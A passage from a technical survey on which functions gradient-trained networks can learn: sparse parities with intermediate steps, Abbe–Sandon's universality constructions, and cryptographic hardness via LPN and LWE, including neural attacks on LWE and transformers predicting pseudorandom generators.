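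Products of three values in the gradient reveal which two positions each step should multiply. If a step's correct value is the product of positions $a$ and $b$, multiplying that value by the values at $a$ and $b$ gives +1 on every example. For nearly any other pair, the result is a random sign. Over 100,000 examples, the results sum to 100,000 for the correct pair and typically to about 300 in magnitude for a wrong pair. One gradient update is therefore enough if the number of examples grows slightly faster than $n^2$ and training uses teacher forcing, which means that the network receives the correct earlier steps when it learns the next one. Without teacher forcing, the theorem requires $\log_2 k$ updates and a filter that blocks later steps until the earlier ones have been learned.

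In the paper's experiments with 64 input bits, a transformer trained only on the final answer completely failed to learn a parity of 32 bits. Intermediate labels alone were not enough, because errors in early steps caused errors in later ones. Adding either teacher forcing or the filter let the model learn the parity. The model had a considerable advantage, though, because its fixed nonlinear function already turned the average of two signs into their product, so it only had to learn which positions to combine.

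*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lets the network learn the multiplication as well. It uses the running product instead of a tree, and proves that a one-layer transformer can learn the parity from a number of examples roughly proportional to $n$. After training, the transformer attends at each step almost entirely to the one new bit it needs. In experiments with 30 input bits, the number of examples needed grew linearly with $k$ when training included the intermediate steps and exponentially when it did not.

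Unusually, their lower bound for training without the steps assumes limited memory rather than statistical queries. If training makes a constant number of passes over the data and stores fewer than about $nk$ bits, it needs a number of examples exponential in $k$. The bound covers SGD on individual examples with no added noise. But for 50 relevant bits out of 100, $nk$ is only 5,000 bits, and practical networks have far more memory than that.

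Intermediate steps can also help in reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This fails if the model almost never generates a correct answer. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving the model the beginning of a correct solution, and revealing less of it as the model's reward on that example improves.

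They tested it on a task called chain-of-parities. The input is a string of bits $X_1,\dots,X_L$, and the model must write $Y_1, Z_1, \dots, Y_L, Z_L$. It may choose each $Y_i$ freely, but each $Z_i$ must equal the XOR of $Z_{i-1}$, $Y_i$ and $X_i$. A random answer in the right format is correct with probability $2^{-L}$, or one in 65,536 for the 16-bit inputs in the experiment. If the model receives everything except the last pair, a random guess at that pair is correct with probability one half.

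The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, and 1,024 training examples. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. With supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward stayed at 0.1, so the model had learned only the format. The model learned the task in under 700 iterations when it was trained with partly revealed solutions. An earlier method that did not adapt the revealed portion to the model's progress reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

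All of these methods need someone to write correct intermediate steps. For a parity with a hidden $S$, that person must already know $S$, and the steps reveal it.

### Optimizers, width and noise

Several results from late 2025 and 2026 change how quickly networks learn parities, but none of them beats the $n^k$ scaling without extra help.

In *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025) modify the optimizer. The gradient for a layer is a matrix that can be split into perpendicular directions of different strengths, and their method gives all of them the same strength so that the weak ones no longer lag behind. They tested it on parities of 2 bits out of 400, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. It greatly shortened the plateau on all three, but they did not measure how training time grows with $n$ and $k$, and the largest problem has only 230,300 candidate parities. The statistical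 query bound allows any computation between queries, so no optimizer can avoid it just by rescaling averaged gradients.

Extra width can replace some of the examples. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, define a network's effective width as the number of truly different functions its hidden units compute, up to a small error. Many units that do nearly the same thing count as one. For sparse parities, they derive the trade-off

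$$\text{examples} \times \text{effective width} \approx n^{k-1},$$

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on $k$. A narrow network needs precise gradients, and therefore many examples, while a network with about $n^{k-1}$ different units can manage with coarse ones. Either way, the product stays the same. The proof concerns gradients with adversarial errors, and the step from errors to examples is an additional assumption. Experiments with 5 to 11 input bits and $k = 3$ roughly matched the predicted growth, but these are very small problems.

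Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, studied noise and the amount of data, using parities of about half the input bits. With 10,000 training steps, a fully connected network learned them on 16 bits from 8,000 examples and on 22 bits from 80,000. A small transformer also learned them on 16 bits from 8,000 examples, but it did worse with more data. On 18 bits, its accuracy on new inputs was 76% with 8,000 examples and 50% with 80,000, because it could no longer fit the training data in the allotted steps. When the number of steps grew in proportion to the data, its accuracy with 80,000 examples was 100%.

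When some labels were wrong, the fully connected networks often memorized the errors. The transformers performed better with wrong labels but had more difficulty with longer parities. The two kinds of network also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause.

Reusing examples reduces the amount of data needed, but not the amount of computation. Both of Paren's networks learned the 16-bit parity from about an eighth of all possible inputs, and Barak and colleagues had already found that networks can learn sparse parities from far fewer than $n^k$ examples if they train on the same examples repeatedly. Paren also cites a 2024 result by Kou and colleagues that SGD using only the sign of each gradient entry learns sparse parities with a number of examples that matches, but does not improve on, the statistical query bound.

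## Starting weights that let SGD learn anything learnable

The exceptions so far make the learning problem easier, through fewer relevant bits, more helpful inputs or more informative labels. Abbe and Sandon leave the problem unchanged and choose only the network and its starting weights. With the right choice, SGD on one example at a time learns parities of every degree in polynomial time. The same method works for anything else that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

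### The theorem

Take a class of target functions, a rule for drawing a target from it at random, and a distribution of inputs. Suppose some algorithm predicts new labels with accuracy $\alpha$, using polynomial time and polynomially many examples. Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD can then train some network of polynomial size to accuracy $\alpha - o(1)$, where $o(1)$ is a loss of accuracy that vanishes as $n$ grows. Training takes polynomially many steps and uses one new example per step. (A first version of the theorem was already in Abbe and Sandon's 2018 paper.)

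The starting weights may depend on the class but not on the particular target. For parities, the same weights must work for all $2^n$ subsets, so a designer cannot write $S$ into them. The weights must also be computable in polynomial time.

The proof builds a network that runs the given learning algorithm while SGD trains the network. Any learning algorithm repeatedly reads an example, computes what to change in its memory, and makes the change. A network can easily do the computing, but updating the memory is hard because a network's only lasting memory is its weights, and SGD changes those by its own rule. The network therefore has to make SGD change only the right weights.

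### Computing with weights that never change

The construction uses an unusual activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. It cubes numbers between −1 and 1, is constant at 2 above 3/2 and at −2 below −3/2, and joins these pieces smoothly.

One part of the network, the computation component, imitates an ordinary logic circuit. Each unit is one logic gate, with 2 standing for true and −2 for false. If a gate's inputs are $a$ and $b$, its unit receives the sum

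$$a + b - 2 \ \text{ for AND}, \qquad a + b + 2 \ \text{ for OR}, \qquad -a \ \text{ for NOT}.$$

For AND, the sum is 2 if both inputs are true, −2 if one is, and −6 if neither is, so the unit outputs 2 only in the first case. In all three kinds of gate the sum is at least 2 in magnitude, which puts every unit on a flat stretch. A weight's gradient is a product that includes the slope of each unit between that weight and the output. Here that slope is zero, so the gradient is zero, and the circuit still works after any number of training steps because SGD never changes these weights.

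### Writing a bit into memory

Each bit of memory is the sign of one weight, positive for 0 and negative for 1. The computation component can read the bit because the sign determines the output of the unit the weight feeds into.

To write a bit, SGD has to reverse the sign of the weight that stores it. This weight is at the start of a chain of units that leads to the network's output. A control unit opens or closes the chain. If the control unit outputs 2, it cancels the signal partway along the chain, so the next unit receives 0. The cube function has slope zero at 0, so no gradient gets through and the bit stays the same. If the control unit outputs 0, both the signal and the gradient pass through. The computation component sets the control units, and so determines which bits the next gradient step can flip.

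The size of the step also has to be right. Turning a weight $w$ into $-w$ means subtracting exactly $2w$, so the learning rate $\gamma$ times the slope of the loss must equal $2w$. Suppose the network outputs 1 when the label is −1, and an open chain contributes an amount $C$ to the final sum. The slope at a weight $w$ in the chain is then $12kC/w$, where $k$ is 1 for the last weight, 3 for the one before it, 9 for the one before that, and so on, because each unit cubes its input. The step flips the weight if

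$$\gamma\cdot\frac{12kC}{w} = 2w, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad w^2 = 6\gamma kC .$$

Abbe and Sandon choose starting weights that satisfy this equation all along the chain, so a single learning rate flips all their signs. An even number of signs flip at a time in each chain, so the chain's contribution to the output doesn't change.

This design is extremely wasteful. The open chains also supply the network's output, so the same number must be open at every step, and the network needs spare memory units to cover any shortfall. With the cubic activation function, the required number is at least $10^{79}$. It does not grow with $n$, so the network's size is still polynomial. Raising inputs to the power 11/9 instead of cubing them would reduce the number to around 1,000.

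### Guessing wrong on purpose

When the output is correct, the loss is already at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and no update reaches the memory. If the network always gave its best prediction, it would learn only from the examples it got wrong. These could be very different from typical examples, and the algorithm the network is running might fail on them.

The solution is to guess the label at random. During the learning phase, the network receives an extra random bit with each example and uses it as the guess. It prepares to store whatever the algorithm would store if the guess were right, then outputs the opposite of the guess. If the guess is right, the output is wrong, so the gradient step stores the prepared bits. If the guess is wrong, the output is right, so nothing changes.

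The label therefore never enters the computation component and only determines whether the gradient step carries out a change the network has already prepared. Each guess is right with probability one half, regardless of the example, so the examples that reach the memory are a fair sample. Training takes about twice as many examples as the original algorithm. A second random bit supplies randomness to algorithms that need it. After a set number of examples, the network stops guessing and outputs its real predictions.

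### Learning a parity this way

For parities, the network stores examples until their inputs are enough to express every other input as a sum, much as in Gaussian elimination. When a new input is a sum of stored inputs, modulo 2, its label is the sum of their labels. Otherwise the network guesses and tries to store the example. With four input bits and $S = \{1,3,4\}$, training might begin like this:

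| Input | Sum of stored inputs? | Guess | Output | Label | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | Output wrong, so the network stores 1100 with label 1 |
| 0110 | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output right, so nothing changes |
| 0011 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | Output wrong, so the network stores 0011 with label 0 |
| 1111 | Yes, 1100 + 0011 | none | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 | Output right, from the stored labels |

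Storing $n$ examples of $n$ bits, each with its label, takes $n(n+1)$ bits of memory. For 100 input bits this is 10,100 bits, plus 7 for a counter. The network needs about $2n$ examples, or 200 in this case, because half of the guesses are wrong. Abbe and Sandon cite a theorem by Raz that any parity learner needs either memory proportional to $n^2$, as this network uses, or exponentially many examples.

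The statistical query lower bound does not apply here because each example's gradient flips particular bits before the next example arrives, instead of being averaged with other gradients.

### Batch size and precision

Practical training rarely uses one example per step. As described earlier, SGD can do no more than a learner restricted to statistical queries if the batch size $b$ is large relative to the gradient precision $\rho$, with $b\rho^2$ well above $\log n$. Abbe and colleagues also prove a positive result for smaller batches: if $b\rho$ is below $1/8$, SGD from suitable starting weights can match any algorithm that learns from examples. (At any batch size, it can do at least as much as a statistical query learner.)

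The positive result relies on the fact that a batch average can reveal an exact count. Suppose labels are 0 or 1, and let $\Phi(x)$ be a list of yes-or-no questions about the input, with answers 1 and 0. Consider the model

$$f_w(x) = 1 - w\cdot\Phi(x), \qquad w = 0 \text{ at the start.}$$

The model outputs 1 on every input, so with the squared loss only examples with label 0 produce a gradient. After one step with learning rate 1, each entry of $w$ is the fraction of examples in the batch that have label 0 and a "yes" to the corresponding question. This fraction is a multiple of $1/b$, so rounding recovers it exactly if the error is less than $1/(2b)$. The stricter limit of $1/(8b)$ on $\rho$ leaves room for other errors in the construction. A similar model computes these fractions for examples with label 1.

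Exact counts are enough to extract a single example. Suppose each batch has 1,000 examples, and 503 in the first batch have label 1. The network picks label 1 with probability 0.503. In the next batch, it counts how many examples with the picked label have 1 as their first input bit, and picks that bit in the same way. Each batch adds one bit. If the inputs are uniformly random, after about ten bits only about one example in a typical batch matches all the picked bits. Once exactly one example matches, every count is 0 or 1, and the network can recover all of that example's remaining bits at once, because a gradient step takes all its counts from the same batch. If no example matches, the network repeats the step with another batch.

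Abbe and colleagues prove that the extracted example has exactly the same distribution as a genuine random example, and that extracting it takes at most $10(n+1)$ batches on average. For uniform inputs and batches of 1,000 examples, a direct calculation gives an average of about 12 batches. Each gradient step can query only one of the two labels, which roughly doubles the number of steps. Collecting the 110 examples that Gaussian elimination needs for 100 bits would therefore take around 2,600 steps and 2.6 million training examples.

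A precision of $d$ bits corresponds to $\rho = 2^{-d}$. A batch of 1,000 needs $\rho$ below 1/8,000, which takes 13 bits. The two limits for 100-bit inputs, ignoring constants in the second, are as follows.

| Bits of precision | SGD can match any learner if the batch is below | SGD is no stronger than statistical queries if the batch is well above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 300,000 |
| 13 | 1,024 | 300 million |
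| 24 | 2.1 million | $10^{15}$ |

For a million weights, a million steps and a 1% allowance for extra error, the constants in the proof raise the 8-bit limit from 300,000 to about 280 million examples per batch. Nobody knows what SGD can do between the two limits, and at 8 bits many ordinary batch sizes fall in this gap. The table also doesn't translate directly to real hardware's number formats, because it assumes evenly spaced values, while floating-point formats space small numbers more finely.

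Full-batch GD can also go beyond statistical queries if it trains on a fixed data set and its precision is finer than $1/(8m)$, where $m$ is the number of examples. For a parity of 100 bits with 110 examples, 10 bits of precision are enough. The network can recover the whole data set by counting, in about 22,000 steps, and then solve for the parity. The earlier impossibility results for GD therefore depend on averaging over so many examples, relative to the precision, that no single one has a visible effect, rather than on using all the data at every step.

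Abbe and colleagues prove that full-batch GD is no stronger than statistical queries, but their proof requires far more data than is used in practice. The number of examples must exceed the number of weights times the number of steps times roughly $1/\rho^2$. For a million weights and a million steps, that is more than a trillion examples even before multiplying by $1/\rho^2$. It is not known whether GD can match every learner with fewer examples and low precision.

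### What breaks universality

Even a little noise in the weights breaks the first construction, because a closed chain works only if the control unit cancels the signal exactly. With noise, a small signal gets through and changes the weights slightly, which lets more signal through at the next step, and the errors can grow faster and faster.

Abbe and Sandon therefore redesigned the memory. The new activation function has an extra flat stretch around 0, so a small leftover signal has no effect, and the network writes to each memory unit only once. During learning it always outputs ½, which is wrong for both labels. If the label is 1, the squared loss has slope −1, and the gradient step adds $w$ to an open unit's weights $w$, doubling them. If the label is −1, the slope is 3, and the step subtracts $3w$, multiplying the weights by −2. Every example now reaches the memory, and the network no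 longer has to output a guess at the label.

This version tolerates noise of up to $1/(n^2T)$ on every weight at every step, where $T$ is the number of steps. In theory this is a substantial amount, since far less noise stops full-gradient training from learning parities. The result is much weaker in practice, because the learning rate is about $2\times10^{83}$ and the proof of noise tolerance assumes more than $10^{23}$ input bits.

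With Gaussian noise on the starting weights and on every update, SGD fails when the learning rate is small, as described earlier. Let $M$ be the number of weights, $B$ the limit on the first three derivatives of the loss, and $p$ the chance that training ever exceeds this limit. The accuracy on a random parity is then at most

$$\frac12 + 2p + O\!\left(\frac{T M^4B^2\gamma^2}{n}\right) + O\!\left(T\,(e/4)^{n/4}\right).$$

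The bound doesn't contradict universality, because the construction keeps the learning rate constant as $n$ grows, which makes the third term too large for the bound to be informative. Universality relies on a single example changing some weights so much that the network can still read the change later, despite the noise. When each step is small, the network can't separate the effect of one example from the effects of the others.

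As described earlier, SGD also fails if each step changes far fewer than $n/\log n$ weights of about $\log n$ bits each. This limit is close to the best possible. Storing one example requires writing $n+1$ bits, and Abbe and Sandon show that SGD can learn parities by changing a number of weights per step proportional to $n$. They say that storing several bits in each weight would reduce this number, to about $n/\log n$ for weights of $\log n$ bits.

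Ordinary random starting weights also remove universality, but through their symmetry. The constructed network has separate parts for memory and computation, and every weight serves a specific purpose. Abbe and Boix-Adserà point out that successful architectures do not depend on such carefully assigned weights.

### A program in the starting weights

The theorem rules out any proof that SGD on networks of polynomial size always fails to learn parities, because SGD succeeds from some starting weights. A negative result therefore needs a further assumption, such as large batches, added noise or random starting weights. Even a mild assumption about the starting weights may be enough. Abbe and colleagues cite work by Malach and others showing that requiring the network's initial output to be close to zero can considerably change what gradient descent can learn.

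The theorem does little to explain why deep learning works. Abbe and Sandon call many of their choices unreasonable, including the activation function and a learning rate so high that training keeps overshooting the minimum. They add that running an algorithm directly is much more efficient than emulating it with SGD. They also sketch a version with more normal settings but do not prove that it works. In that version, memory weights start at a local maximum of the loss, so that a small push from one example grows over later steps until the weight settles at its new value.

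Here SGD runs a program that someone has written into the starting weights. In the parity network, the program determines which examples to store and how to combine them, and the gradient steps only write bits into memory. Designing this network requires knowing how to learn parities. Ordinary training starts without such a program, so the theorem gives no reason to expect ordinary training to find an algorithm like Gaussian elimination by itself.

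Abbe and Sandon describe a network that avoids the need to write a specific program. For $n$ input bits, it runs every program of up to $\log\log n$ bits on the same examples, tests the results on new examples, and keeps the most accurate one. Given a limit of $n^c$ on examples and on time per example, the same starting weights work for any class that is learnable within that limit, once $n$ is large enough. But with a million input bits, the network tries only programs of up to 4 bits, and including a program of 1,000 bits would require at least $2^{2^{1000}}$ input bits.

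Without such a limit, a single network that could learn whatever some algorithm learns would have to learn every easily computed function, because an algorithm that ignores the data can trivially learn any one such function, as with a fixed parity. Abbe and colleagues note that no network can learn all of them under mild cryptographic assumptions.

Training a network of polynomial size for $T$ steps with batches of $b$ examples is itself an algorithm that uses $Tb$ examples, and it runs in polynomial time if $T$ and $b$ are polynomial. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, SGD cannot learn it efficiently either, whatever the starting weights. This limit applies to pseudorandom functions, if they exist, but not to parities.

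## Functions that no efficient method can learn from examples

Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent but easy to learn by Gaussian elimination. Some other functions probably can't be learned efficiently by any method, because any efficient algorithm for learning them could be used to break a cipher or solve a problem that cryptographers have failed to solve for decades.

Unlike the lower bound for statistical queries, these results depend on unproven assumptions. However, they apply to every efficient algorithm, including SGD on single examples, for which the earlier bounds are weakest.

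### Pseudorandom functions

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced pseudorandom functions in the 1980s and built them from a simpler tool, a generator that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. For example, the generator might turn 128 bits into 256. To evaluate the function on the input 01, we run the generator on a 128-bit key and keep the left half of the output because the first bit is 0. We then run the generator on that half and keep the right half because the second bit is 1, which gives the function's value. A 100-bit input takes only 100 runs, and if the generator's output looks random to every efficient observer, so do the function's outputs.

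An observer could use even a weak learner to distinguish a keyed function from a random one. If the learner were right 51% of the time, for example, it would make about 51,000 correct predictions in 100,000 tests on the keyed function, but only about 50,000, give or take 160, on a random function. The observer may also choose which inputs to try, so a learner that can ask for the label of any input fails too, even though it could easily learn a parity this way.

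Functions that are hard to learn can be simple. Kearns and Valiant showed in 1989 that an efficient learner for small Boolean formulas, finite automata or constant-depth threshold circuits (a basic kind of neural network) could break the RSA cryptosystem. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (Song, Zadik and Bruna, 2021) cites a similar result by Klivans and Sherstov for intersections of half-spaces, which a single layer of threshold units followed by an AND can compute.

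A real cipher also fits in a small network. Cryptographers believe that AES-128, a widely used block cipher, behaves like a pseudorandom function, and standard circuits for it have fewer than 40,000 logic gates. Two ReLU units can compute any gate. For example, the XOR of two bits $a$ and $b$ is $[a+b]_+ - 2[a+b-1]_+$. A network can therefore compute the cipher, with its key built in, using fewer than 100,000 units, not counting those that only carry values from one layer to the next.

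### Parities with wrong labels

Parity seems to become hard for every efficient method to learn once some labels are wrong. In learning parity with noise (LPN), each label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, independently of the others. The following eight examples come from the parity with $S = \{1,3,4\}$, and one label is wrong.

| Input | True parity | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | 1 |
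| 0110 | 1 | 1 |
| 0011 | 0 | 0 |
| 1011 | 1 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1 | 0 |
| 1110 | 0 | 0 |
| 1001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0111 | 0 | 0 |

The correct subset disagrees with one label, and each of the other 15 disagrees with at least three, so a learner can find it by trying all 16. With 100 bits and 20% of labels wrong, about 400 examples still determine the parity, but there are $2^{100}$ subsets to try. Gaussian elimination would need 100 correctly labeled examples, and the chance that 100 randomly chosen examples are all labeled correctly is about 2 in 10 billion.

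The best-known general attack, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, uses more examples to save computation. For the 100-bit problem, one could divide the positions into four blocks of 25. The attack sorts the examples by their bits in the first block, then adds pairs with the same bits there, using addition modulo 2, which makes that block all zeros. Two more rounds do the same for the second and third blocks. Each remaining example is a sum of eight original ones and can have nonzero bits only in the last block, so the attacker can try all $2^{25}$ subsets of that block.

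But errors accumulate as labels are added. A sum of eight labels is right only when an even number of them are wrong, which happens 50.8% of the time. A few hundred thousand of these sums are enough to identify the correct subset. Each round of cancelling uses about $2^{25}$ examples, so the attack needs about 100 million in total. In general its running time is $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, which is less than $2^n$ but still far too long to be practical for 1,000 bits at this noise rate.

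The attack takes polynomial time on a known block of about $\log n \times \log\log n$ bits. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman used this to obtain the separation from statistical queries described earlier.

### SGD and a sum modulo 8

Abbe and Boix-Adserà use LPN to show that SGD cannot learn certain fixed functions from an ordinary random start. Their simplest case is the parity of the first half of the input bits, with Gaussian noise added to each label. The earlier symmetry argument also applies to SGD, so a fully connected network that learned this parity could learn any other parity of half the bits. It would therefore solve LPN.

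Their main example is the sum of all the inputs modulo 8,

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n \pmod 8,$$

where each input is +1 or −1. Reordering the inputs does not change this function, so the proof uses sign flips instead. From a symmetric start, such as a Gaussian one, a network that can learn $f$ can also learn it after someone has secretly flipped the signs of some inputs. The secret flips can hide a parity. Let $s_j$ be +1 if $j$ is in $S$ and −1 if it is not. Then

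$$\sum_j s_jx_j \equiv 2\,p_S(x) + 2|S| - 2 - \sum_j x_j \pmod 8 .$$

For $S = \{1,3,4\}$ and the input 1100, which is (−1, −1, +1, +1) in signs, the left side is −1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. The parity is −1, so the right side is −2 + 6 − 2 − 0 = 2.

Apart from the parity, every term on the right-hand side is easy to compute from the input and the size of $S$. Someone with noisy examples of an unknown parity could therefore relabel them as noisy examples of the flipped sum, train the network on them, and work out the parity from the network's predictions. If LPN is hard, this cannot succeed in polynomial time, so the network cannot learn the sum.

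With modulus 4, the flipped sum is not hard to learn, because flipping an input changes the sum by 2 or −2, which are equal modulo 4. The result therefore depends only on the ordinary sum and the number of flips.

Unlike the earlier bounds, this theorem needs no noise in the gradients, holds for any batch size, and covers optimizers such as Adam. But it needs noise in the labels, and it only rules out accurate learning, with a threshold of 0.0001 in mean squared error. Always guessing the average gives an error of about 5, so the theorem does not rule out partial learning. Its assumption is slightly stronger than LPN at one fixed noise rate, because the proof lets the rate shrink slowly as the input grows.

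If LPN is hard, there is also a limit on what can be learned from final answers alone. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, study a simple model of text generation in which the same rule generates every bit. The probability that the next bit is 1 is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits. They prove that a learner who sees every generated bit can learn to predict the final one in polynomial time. If LPN is hard, no efficient learner can do this from only the starting bits and the final bit, even for sequences of at most $d$ steps. The earlier results on intermediate steps left open whether a better training method could do without them. Under the LPN assumption, no efficient method can do so for the whole class of rules, though one might for particular rules in it.

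### Learning with errors and periodic functions

Learning with errors (LWE) replaces bits with whole numbers modulo $q$. The secret is a vector $s$, each input is a random vector $a$, and the label is the inner product of the two modulo $q$, plus a small random error. With $q = 17$ and the secret (3, 5, 2), four examples might be:

| Input | Exact inner product modulo 17 | Error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
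| (4, 1, 7) | 14 | +1 | 15 |
| (9, 16, 2) | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| (5, 11, 13) | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| (2, 8, 3) | 1 | +1 | 2 |

Each label is nearly right, but elimination quickly magnifies the errors. Dividing an equation by 2 modulo 17 means multiplying it by 9, since 2 × 9 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. An error of 1 then becomes 9, and no number modulo 17 is farther from 0.

Part of the confidence in LWE comes from its connection to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The shortest vector problem is to find the grid point closest to the origin, other than the origin itself. Takhanov recounts that an efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for an approximate version of this problem, and that every known attack on LWE with polynomially many examples takes exponential time. The connection to lattices gives an unusually strong guarantee because solving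 random LWE problems would mean solving the approximate problem on even the hardest lattices.

Song and colleagues carry this hardness over to a very simple neural network target. Their function is a single cosine,

$$f(x) = \cos(2\pi\gamma\, w\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is a Gaussian input with $d$ coordinates, $w$ is a hidden direction of length 1, and $\gamma$ controls how fast the function oscillates. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can approximate it well if its width grows polynomially with $\gamma$. Like the inner product in LWE, $\gamma\, w\cdot x$ affects the label only through its remainder, in this case modulo 1.

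They prove that if the frequency $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt d$ and the label errors can be as large as one over some polynomial in $d$, even weak learning is as hard as the approximate shortest vector problem. With 100 coordinates, a frequency of 20 is enough. Unlike Barzilai and Shamir's result for SGD, which concerns periodic functions of this kind, this result does not depend on the training method.

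Noise is essential to the hardness here too. If the labels are almost exact, an algorithm by Song and colleagues learns the cosine in polynomial time from $d+1$ examples. Each label determines $\gamma\, w\cdot x$ up to its sign and an unknown whole number. The algorithm finds these whole numbers with LLL, a classic method for finding short vectors in lattices, and then solves linear equations for $w$. The lower bounds for gradients and statistical queries do not apply to this algorithm, just as they do not apply to Gaussian elimination, which learns noiseless parities.

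However, it needs labels with an error below about $e^{-d^3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. For 100 coordinates, the labels must be correct to over 400,000 decimal places, while ordinary computer arithmetic keeps between 7 and 16.

### Training networks to attack LWE

Gradients carry almost no information about a typical LWE secret. Takhanov considers uniformly random secrets with $n$ entries and inputs whose entries are drawn uniformly from $0$ to $a-1$. Apart from factors that depend on the network and the loss, the variance of a gradient entry over the choice of secret is at most about

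$$q\,a^{-n/2}.$$

When the inputs use the full range, $a = q$ and the bound becomes $q^{1-n/2}$. Takhanov takes $q \approx 2^{10}$ and $n \approx 544$ as typical of real cryptographic systems, which puts the bound on the variance at about $10^{-800}$. The bound is probably not tight, since for $q = 2$ it is about $2^{-n/2}$ while the exact argument for parities gives $2^{-n}$, but the difference hardly matters when the variance is this small.

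Limiting each entry to 16 possible values raises the bound by almost 500 orders of magnitude, to about $10^{-324}$, which is still far too small for training to work. Narrowing the input range is therefore not enough on its own to make these functions learnable this way, at least for random secrets of this length.

The successful attacks also rely on sparse secrets, in which most entries are 0 and the rest are 1 or −1. Some systems for computing on encrypted data use such secrets for speed. SALSA, an attack from 2022, trained a transformer to predict LWE labels and then extracted the secret from the trained model. In the results that Takhanov reproduces, each secret had 50 entries, with 16% to 30% of them 1 and the rest 0. SALSA recovered every secret completely when the inputs covered 40% of the full range, but only about 80% of the entries when they covered 65%.

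Guessing 0 for every entry would come close to that second figure. If 20% of a secret's entries are 1, this guess is 80% accurate, and SALSA was 82% accurate. At the other densities, SALSA was between 2 and 8 percentage points more accurate than the guess. A moderate change in the range of the inputs therefore made the difference between complete recovery and almost none.

Takhanov's calculations are consistent with this. For small moduli (3, 5 and 7) and sparse secrets, he computed how far the labels of two inputs are from being independent, which is the main term in the bound on gradient variance. The number of possible secrets alone accounted for 74% to 83% of the variation in the logarithm of this quantity, and adding the input range raised that to 85% to 96%.

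An attacker normally cannot choose the inputs, and narrow ones are too rare to wait for. With 50 entries, the chance that a random input lies entirely within 40% of the range is about $10^{-20}$. The attacks instead add and subtract many examples to produce inputs with small entries. Finding good combinations is a lattice problem, and each combination adds up the errors in the labels. Much of the work in these attacks therefore happens before training and does not involve neural networks.

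According to Takhanov, an attack with heavy preprocessing of this kind had approached the sizes in post-quantum standards by 2025, but again only for sparse secrets. ML-KEM, the main post-quantum standard for exchanging keys, uses small secrets that are not sparse, because more than 60% of their entries are nonzero. The attacks are a good reason to avoid sparse secrets, but they are not evidence that gradient descent can solve LWE in general.

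### Random number generators that transformers can predict

Not everything that looks random is hard to learn. Many programs use a linear congruential generator, which produces each number from the one before it:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + c \pmod m .$$

With $m = 16$, $a = 5$, $c = 3$ and a starting value of 0, the sequence begins 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5. The numbers alternate between even and odd, and each one is 4 more, modulo 16, than the number four places earlier, so the sequence is more regular than it looks. When the modulus is a power of 2, the lowest bit of a full-length sequence repeats every 2 steps, the next bit every 4 steps, and so on.

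Transformers can learn to use this pattern. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) trained them on sequences from many generators and tested them on new values of $a$ and $c$, which the model had to infer from earlier numbers in the sequence. When the modulus was fixed, the models succeeded with values up to $2^{32}$. For a modulus of 2,048, a single layer with one attention head was enough. The model copied the repeating low bits from a number that appeared a power of 2 steps earlier, then computed the higher bits. Its accuracy therefore jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and later powers of 2 in the sequence.

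When the modulus was also new, the task was harder and the models needed at least three layers. They succeeded for moduli up to $2^{16}$. During training, they first learned to copy sequences short enough to repeat within the context, and only much later learned the rule that generates longer ones.

The pattern is harder to find with permuted congruential generators. They output only some of the bits of $x_t$, after shifting, XORing and rotating them. One of them is the default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers of up to 50 million weights to predict several types, with moduli up to $2^{22}$. Published attacks on these generators assume that the attacker knows $m$ and $a$, but the transformers predicted sequences with values of $a$ that were not in the training data. A model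 reached 95% accuracy after 256 steps even on a simpler generator that output only one bit per step, with a modulus of $2^{16}$.

For moduli of $2^{20}$ and above, models trained only on the target modulus made almost no progress in 75,000 steps. Models succeeded when they started from the weights of a model trained on a smaller modulus and saw a few sequences from that smaller modulus early in training. Similar curricula help networks learn parities.

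These results may not extend to real generators because of how the required number of outputs scales. To reach 90% accuracy, a model needed about $\tfrac12\sqrt m$ outputs, or 1,024 for a modulus of $2^{22}$. NumPy's default generator has a 128-bit state, so the same rule would require about $9\times10^{18}$ outputs. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of bits in $m$, so even for this family the method does not scale like an efficient attack.

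Neither family is cryptographically secure or was designed to be. For a linear congruential generator with a known power-of-2 modulus and a full-length sequence, three consecutive numbers are enough to find $a$ and $c$. In the example, the first differences are 3 and −1, so $3a \equiv -1$ modulo 16, which gives $a = 5$ and then $c = 3$. The context that the transformers needed grew as the fourth root of $m$, which is 256 for a modulus of $2^{32}$. As with parity, a direct algebraic method needs far less data than training does. The experiments show that a function can pass statistical tests of randomness and still be learnable.

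### Cryptographic assumptions after the attacks of 2026

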